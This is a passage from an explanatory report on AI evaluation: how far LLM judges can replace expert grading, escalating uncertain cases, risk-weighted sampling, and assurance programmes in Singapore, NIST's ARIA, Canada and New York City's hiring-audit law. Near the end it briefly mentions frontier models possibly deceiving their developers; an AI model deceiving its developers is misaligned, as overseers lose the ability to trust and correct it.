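Counting the judge's mistakes shows why. They consist of missed failures and false alarms, while the system's failures consist of missed failures and caught failures. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures, there must be at least as many false alarms as caught failures. At least half of the judge's flags are then wrong. Let P be the share of flags that are right, R the share of failures that the judge catches, f the share of outputs that are failures, and g the share that the judge flags. Then

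ρ² = (P − f)/(1 − f) × (R − g)/(1 − g)

For a judge that does better than chance, the first factor is at most one half when P is at most one half, and the second is at most 1. Take a system that fails 10 per cent of the time and a judge that catches every failure but raises one false alarm for each failure it catches. The judge is right 90 per cent of the time, but 300 expert grades plus unlimited machine grades are only as informative as 540 expert grades.

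This limit does not apply to the rejection letters, because the judge agrees with the expert on 84 per cent of them and only 74 per cent are good. A judge could in principle save more than half the grades there, but this one saves much less. In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was usually below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system it judged. The clear exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the leading models that judged it.

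Without a correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its answers are used as the key. System A gets those 80 and five others right, for a true score of 85, while system B gets those 80 and 15 others right, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Real systems don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models, the order changed a great deal.

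The limit is looser when the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the system it grades. This may happen when checking a piece of work is much easier than doing it, or when an employer uses one of the best current models to check letters from a cheap one. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of expert grades needed to a quarter. The limit is tightest for whoever tests the newest systems, since no stronger judge exists yet. Halving the number of expert grades is still useful when each takes an hour, as in GDPval.

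### Passing on the difficult cases

The correction improves an average but does not change individual verdicts. An employer that wants to stop bad letters before they go out could instead use escalation, where the judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others on. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set how confident the judge must be to decide a case.

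They start with a few hundred cases that people have graded. Suppose there are 500 and the employer will tolerate 10 per cent disagreement. At a strict threshold, the judge decides 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9 per cent, which is within the limit. At a looser threshold, it decides 300 cases and disagrees on 25, or 8.3 per cent. The true rate could then be as high as nearly 11 per cent, so the employer keeps the stricter threshold. In Jung and colleagues' version, the threshold found this way meets the target in at least nine out of ten repetitions of the whole procedure.

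The method also needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues found that a model's own stated confidence was a poor measure, because models overestimated how often people would agree with them. They got better results by showing the model examples of how several people had graded, asking it to grade as each of them would, and using the agreement among these simulated graders as the measure of confidence.

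They applied this to a chain of three models, in which a cheap model passed its uncertain cases to a better one and the last model left its uncertain cases ungraded. When they required 90 per cent agreement with people on comparisons of summaries, the chain decided 56 per cent of cases. On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 78 per cent of the time when it judged every case. The chain reached 80 per cent agreement on the 78 per cent of cases it decided, at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. These models are old, and current ones could probably decide more cases.

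If a chain of models decides 56 per cent of the employer's 10,000 letters, the expert is left with 4,400. They would take her about 370 hours, nearly 15 times what the employer can pay for. A second expert would probably also disagree with her more often on these letters than on the ones the chain decided. In Jung and colleagues' chatbot data, an average of 90 per cent of human graders agreed with the majority on the cases that the models decided, and 82 per cent on those they left undecided.

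Leaving the difficult letters ungraded would distort the results. If 90 per cent of the decided letters pass and the expert would have passed half of the rest, the true pass rate is about 72 per cent. Dorner and colleagues warn about this bias, which can also affect comparisons between systems, because a judge may be unsure about different kinds of output from each.

Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 letters hint that a disability counted against the applicant, but so politely that the judge passes 80 of them with high confidence. Those 80 are only 1.4 per cent of the 5,600 letters that the judge decides, so the guarantee of at most 10 per cent disagreement still holds, and the expert sees none of them. A stricter threshold won't help if the judge's confidence is as high for these letters as for harmless ones. The expert therefore has to read some of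 the letters that the judge decides, and a random 50 would give her only about an even chance of finding at least one of the 80.

The threshold also depends on the cases used to set it. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on outputs from some models and applied them to outputs from others, and the guarantee still held in more than 90 per cent of runs. This is reassuring about ordinary changes of model, but it is weaker evidence that the guarantee would hold for a new kind of fault that none of the original graders had encountered.

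### Spending hours where mistakes cost most

Neither random sampling nor escalation takes account of how much harm a mistake does. A confusing letter wastes an applicant's afternoon, while a discriminatory one may cost someone a career and the employer a lawsuit. The benefit of having an expert read a letter is roughly the chance that the judge has missed something serious, multiplied by the cost of missing it. In this invented example, the cost of one faulty routine letter counts as 1:

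| Type of letter | Number | Chance of a missed fault | Cost of a missed fault | Benefit per letter read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rejection | 9,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Applicant asked for disability adjustments | 800 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Reply to a formal complaint | 200 | 5% | 20 | 1 |

If the expert reads 300 letters at random, the expected benefit is about 21. If she reads all 200 replies to complaints and 100 of the letters about disability, it is 250. But then nobody reads the routine letters, so the employer would not learn if their fault rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

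A compromise is to read 100 letters of each type, for a benefit of about 151. The employer can still estimate the overall pass rate, because it knows each letter's chance of selection. It counts each complaint reply it reads as two, each disability letter as eight and each routine letter as 90. The estimate will be less precise than one from a simple random sample, because one unusual routine letter counts as 90.

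The costs in the table are value judgements, and someone else might have chosen 500 instead of 50. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) leave such weights to experts in the subject. Their example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. The testers break a broad requirement, such as not increasing the risk of transmission, into criteria that they can check in a single response and mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". The experts weight each criterion by the consequences of failing it. Failing to ask whether a patient is vaccinated might have a much larger weight than failing to ask for the patient's name.

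The same weights can be used to measure how much of the important material a test covers. If one criterion has a weight of 10 and four others have a weight of 1 each, a test of the four light ones covers 80 per cent of the criteria but only 29 per cent of the weight. A machine can calculate this weighted coverage. Under Hollek and colleagues' method, experts in the subject approve the description of the field, judge whether the tests are relevant and sign the final report. They therefore spend relatively little time on individual responses and more on decisions that affect all the responses.

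### Harms off the list and standards in dispute

All these methods estimate how an expert would judge existing outputs. If she shares the recruiters' dislike of career gaps, the corrected pass rate will reflect it.

When experts hold different standards, someone must also decide which one to apply, because the methods cannot settle that. Psychiatrist A's grades would lead to a different corrected score for the same chatbot than psychiatrist C's would.

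Unlisted harms are also missed, because they are absent from the material being checked. A parent who gave up halfway through the application form never received a letter, so she isn't in any sample of letters and no judge can flag her case as uncertain. She is also missing from the table of costs until somebody adds a row. Hollek and colleagues make the subject expert responsible for noting gaps in coverage, but a machine can only measure coverage of the criteria that people have written down.

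The employer could use five of its 25 hours for ten half-hour conversations with people who abandoned the form. The expert would then grade 240 letters instead of 300, and the margin of error on the weighted estimate would grow from 4.2 to 4.6 points. The formulas can't predict what those people would say, but the loss of precision is small enough to make the conversations worth trying.

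## How assurance programmes combine tests and judgement

An employer with 25 hours available can decide for itself how many letters its expert reads and how many former applicants she talks to. A public programme has to make these decisions for many organisations at once, and also decide who does the checking and which systems should be checked most. Singapore, the US standards institute NIST, Canada's government and New York City have each made these decisions differently.

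### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025. By May it had paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI application with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for the public. In 12 of the 17, a person checked the output in normal use.

The testers automated much of the work of producing test cases. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the firm Guardrails AI asked the airport's staff what kinds of people use it, then had a language model write many questions they might ask. Another firm, PRISM Eval, generated thousands of hostile prompts for the same chatbot. The text of the AI Verify Foundation's report lists 14 projects graded by LLM judges and 13 by human reviewers, while its table reverses the numbers. Either way, at least ten of the 17 projects used both. The reviewers graded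 small tests themselves and checked the LLM judges' verdicts on larger ones.

The testers also needed experts at every other stage, but the deployers chose which risks to test. These included accuracy for 15 applications and unfair bias for five. None of the eight risk categories covered wider effects, such as those on jobs or on people who never deal with the application.

Many projects took 50 to 100 hours, spread over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Computing and language model charges seem to have been minor, so most of the cost was people's time, even where programs ran the tests. Only four projects reported difficulty getting access to experts, while 13 struggled with test data. The two problems overlap, though, because experts have to label the data and write the scenarios that a model uses to generate more. Access may also have been easy because many deployers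 could ask their own staff, which an uninvited auditor is less able to do.

The pilot is good evidence of how testers work and what the work costs them. The organisers did not see the test results, so the pilot does not show how many of the 17 applications were fit for use.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), a test can last up to three months and ends in a published case study, but it doesn't bring regulatory approval. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors. That probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The new ones include an AI agent for hiring and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and young people. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore AI sandbox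 highlights shift toward deployment-level governance*, sees these projects as part of a move from testing models in general to testing what a system does where people use it.

Tests designed for one setting are hard to reuse in another. In the pilot, the software company Fourtitude's Malaysian chatbot was tested for remarks about religion, culture and race. When the company tested a customer-service chatbot in the sandbox with a different testing firm, the risks also included politics and the royal family. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections, insights and readiness for 2026* (2025) reports that developers can't reuse guardrails, the rules about what an application may and may not say, in a new setting without changing them.

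Thirty applications in about 15 months is about two a month. A separate sandbox for AI agents, which Singapore's government ran with Google, was slower. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes three uses that the partners studied over about four months. These schemes were not meant to test everything, and published case studies may help organisations that didn't take part. But a country with thousands of applications in use would need many more testers, and buyers would need a way to tell good testers from bad ones.

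Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing firms in May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation names six interested firms, at least five of which had taken part in the pilot. Accreditation will make existing experts easier to find, and if it brings them more business, it may eventually attract new ones.

### Three levels of testing at NIST

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests each application in three ways, each closer to ordinary use than the last. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Depending on the scenario, an application had to describe television series without giving away the plot, plan meals or plan trips.

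These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A plot twist represented private or dangerous information, for example, and an invented landmark represented any confident false statement. This let members of the public attack the applications without doing any damage. But somebody still has to show that a model that doesn't reveal the end of *Friends* will also protect a patient's medical records.

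Model testing, the cheapest level, uses a fixed list of prompts. The travel planner got five, including one about how the best route would change if a friend used a wheelchair. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a single engineer typically ran this level from a script. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for their own purposes, such as planning a meal that suits their diet, then answer a questionnaire, which includes a question about how likely they are to cook the meal. The paper's scores for three of the applications draw on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

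Only the questions in the first level were automated. People graded the answers at all three levels, and Greenberg and colleagues say they used no LLM judges. Across the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. The appendices from NIST (2025) list 185 verdicts that an application had broken one of its rules, 445 that it had not and 111 of "unable to determine". In another 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. NIST also gives calibrated verdicts, 49 of yes and 218 of no. Violations therefore made up 29 per cent of the clear verdicts before calibration and 18 per cent after it. Some of that drop may be due to the choice of conversations in the smaller set, but an organisation that relied on the uncalibrated figure could have had a considerably worse opinion of its application.

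NIST converted all the annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk that the application doesn't do its job reliably:

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

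NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application with a different task. The comparison within each column is more useful. The scripted test gave the lowest risk of the three levels for the travel planner and the television guide, but by far the highest for the meal planner, so testers could not have run it alone and corrected its score by a fixed amount. To explain the meal planner's result, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, that this model may do badly on single scripted questions, or that the script may not resemble how people plan meals. They also point out that the high scores come from small samples.

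Users and annotators also disagreed, in both directions. In field testing, users gave the television guide a risk score of 5.00, while annotators who read similar conversations gave it 3.58. For the meal planner, the users' score was 2.03 and the annotators' was 3.56. Someone who likes a recipe may not notice that the model ignored half of the request, which could explain the users' lower score.

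The overall score is the highest of the three levels. This rule is cautious, but it lets one small, noisy test determine the result. If NIST had taken the average, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues present the scores as a way to describe an application and find its weak points. They don't use them to rank models because the method cannot yet express how uncertain the scores are.

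ARIA is more realistic than a benchmark, and it costs more. Before the pilot, Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute, including social scientists and statisticians, none of them full time. Greenberg and colleagues warn of substantial upfront investment in specialised labour. Even so, the pilot measured only how well applications worked and what users thought of them after a session, not their wider impact on society. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions that the programme might later examine effects on the workforce, if it has the resources.

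Expert work can also be lost if the results are not published, even though the experts' time costs just as much. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, as part of ARIA. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that the findings remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

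### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the scheme, has assigned points to each possible answer on the assessment form. The questions cover matters such as how long a decision's effects last, how easily someone can reverse them, and what data the system uses. A program adds up the points and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum.

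Each band of 25 percentage points is an impact level, from I to IV, which determines the department's duties. From level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision in every case. The cheap judgements that officials make at their desks when they fill in the form therefore determine where the government will pay for expensive ones.

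Officials can also earn points for mitigation, such as consulting people or documenting how they test the data. If they score at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the Secretariat's formula takes 15 per cent off the impact score. For a system with a raw score of 58 per cent, this reduction moves it from level III to level II, where a machine may make decisions without a person. That may be reasonable if the precautions work, but officials earn the points for taking precautions, and the score doesn't measure whether a consultation changed anything.

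The scheme is consistent, in that two departments that give the same answers get the same duties. Because departments have to publish their assessments, outsiders can also see which answers produced which points. But the result depends on the officials' answers, which can be wrong. An official might write that the effects of refusing a housing benefit are easy to reverse because applicants can appeal. A family that loses its home while waiting for the appeal would disagree. The official may be answering honestly, but he has a reason to prefer the lower level. A reviewer who knows about housing might correct him, but the scheme doesn't require one at level I.

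### New York's impact ratio

New York City chose a single calculation. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, employers have to commission a bias audit from an independent auditor every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The core of the audit is the impact ratio:

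impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose the hiring tool passes 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Lawyers often compare such ratios with 0.8, a rule of thumb from American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has still complied with it.

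A ratio is an estimate, like any other test score. With these 1,000 applicants, its 95 per cent range runs from about 0.53 to 0.83, so even a gap of ten percentage points doesn't quite rule out a true ratio above 0.8.

The ratio is useful because every auditor calculates the same thing, and an untrained reader can see that 0.67 is worse than 0.95. In Singapore's pilot, the testing firm Fairly also used impact ratios by sex and race for a tool that screens job candidates. But a common formula doesn't make the results fully comparable. A firm whose advertisements put off all but the most determined women may report an excellent ratio, because the women who do apply are unusually strong candidates.

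Pooling records can also hide disparities. The city's rules allow several employers to share an audit based on their combined records. Suppose one firm passes 50 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men, and another passes 100 of 500 women and 50 of 500 men. Each firm has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the first disadvantages women and the second disadvantages men. Together they pass 150 of 1,000 women and 150 of 1,000 men, so the impact ratio in their shared audit is 1.

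The audits that the law requires are also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, uses the term "disparate impact audit" because the audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender. They don't cover disability or age. They also don't check whether the tool picks suitable people, and a tool that chose at random would tend towards a ratio of 1. Conflicts between measures of fairness don't arise, because the law specifies only one. Employers in the town with one shared hiring tool could publish good audits every year without changing how they hire.

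### Who obeys, and who checks

Few employers published anything at first. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found only five companies' results, using tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). The following winter, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

*Null Compliance* shows why outsiders can't know whether the more than 370 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper, the city's rules define this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a person. An employer that weighs the tool's score equally with an interview can decide, without telling anyone, that it needs no audit. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which the absence of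 an audit is neither compliance nor proof of a violation.

The same discretion may explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. An employer can calculate the ratio privately, ask a lawyer whether the tool is covered, and publish only if the number looks good. If employers do this, the published audits are a poor guide to the tools they use.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 over the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the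 data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

Some of those are matters of judgement, and the Comptroller's 17 are only potential violations, so the true number may be lower. Even so, a count of one is hard to believe. A program can do the calculation in a bias audit in a moment, but a reviewer has to ask where the data came from and whether the auditor had a stake in the result. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had staff with the technical knowledge to help, but DLA Piper reports that the department didn't consult them when it judged potential violations. The department also didn't use its own formal workbook for such reviews.

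The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if the employer hasn't told them it exists.

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a single violation that lasts a year. If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent, the expected fine is about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit. A requirement that is easy to state and calculate can therefore fail because it lacks a fairly small amount of expert attention. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling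 of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which is a much broader question than how often a tool selects people from each group.

### Auditors for frontier developers

The newest rules concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

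The expertise an audit requires depends on what the auditor has to decide. To check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, an auditor mostly reads documents and logs, and a competent accountant could learn to do much of this. But a company could pass such an audit by complying fully with a bad policy. Deciding whether the tests were good enough to rule out a serious danger requires someone who could have designed them.

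*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people who can carry out expert evaluations or red teaming at scale work for AI labs. The number needed may not be very large. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for three months a year, 25 people could do all the work full time. The difficulty is finding 25 who have not recently worked for any of the ten developers and do not hope to. Evaluators embedded in a company can examine a model during development, instead of getting only a few days with it before release. But they work on the company's premises and on its terms, and if the company has only made a voluntary pledge, it can end the arrangement.

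Ordinary uses of AI pose the opposite problem. If 10,000 employers each needed a 75-hour test, like many of those in Singapore, the work would take 750,000 hours, or more than 400 people working full time for a year. The testers would need to know something about recruitment, medicine or Malaysia, for example, and people with that background could do the work with some training in testing. They wouldn't need to understand how a frontier model might deceive its developers.

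Kennedy and colleagues propose recruiting from the public. For the ARIA pilot, anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could sign up as a red teamer, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then picked the team for the security conference in Virginia from the 30 highest scorers. A contest like this finds able people whom no employer has certified, and it costs little because organisers can select mostly on contestants' results. A similar exercise in Singapore recruited people from nine countries to look for cultural bias in several languages. Kennedy and colleagues helped to run these events, so they have a reason to favour the approach, and being able to trick a meal planner is only part of what an auditor needs. Still, public recruitment looks like a more promising way to widen the pool than waiting for staff to leave the labs and become auditors.

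### Who decides the level of risk

Because experts are scarce, most programmes try to apply a principle of proportionality, giving riskier systems more scrutiny. The UK spectrum divides the work differently, by matching techniques to the kind of property under test. The cultural effects of a chatbot that recommends films are very hard to measure, but few people would convene an expert panel to assess it because the risk is low. A tool that calculates drug doses can be tested against a formula, but a hospital should still have a pharmacist review it because errors could harm patients.

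To apply the principle, someone has to say how risky a system is before anybody has assessed it:

| Scheme | Who decides how much scrutiny a system gets | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | The organisation that deploys it | Its own ranking of the risks |
| ARIA pilot | NIST | The same three levels of testing for every application |
| Canada's assessment | The department that wants to use it | Points for answers on a form |
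| Local Law 144 | The city, then the employer | Use in hiring or promotion, and how much weight the output has |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The state | Computing power used in training, and the developer's revenue |

In Singapore, Canada and New York, the organisation that would have to pay for the scrutiny has a lot of influence over how much takes place. This makes sense because the organisation usually knows the system and its users better than any regulator does. A false answer is riskier for a Canadian department, which has to publish the form, than for a New York employer, which can decide in private that the law doesn't apply.

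California's thresholds are less open to dispute. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Engineers and accountants can check both figures. But the thresholds are based on the size of the developer and its model, so a modest hiring tool stays below them even if every employer in a region uses it.

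Any such sorting is itself a cheap test, and it will miss some dangerous systems and flag some safe ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 50 are dangerous. A full expert assessment costs $20,000 and a form costs $500, so fully assessing every system would cost $20 million. If the form correctly flags 40 of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 95 of the others, the forms cost $500,000 and the 135 full assessments cost $2.7 million, for a total of $3.2 million. This saves $16.8 million, but no expert looks at the other ten dangerous systems. If a full assessment would have prevented the harm, the form is the better choice only if each missed system does less than about $1.7 million of damage on average.

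As with the letters that an LLM judge decides alone, an agency can only find out how many dangerous systems the form misses by checking some of the 865 that it didn't flag. Full assessments of 50 of them, chosen at random, would cost another $1 million and have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous ones. An agency short of staff will be inclined to wait for complaints instead of spending that much on a check that will often find nothing. New York's department is allowed to look for violations without a complaint, but it declined the Comptroller's recommendation to set up a process for doing so.
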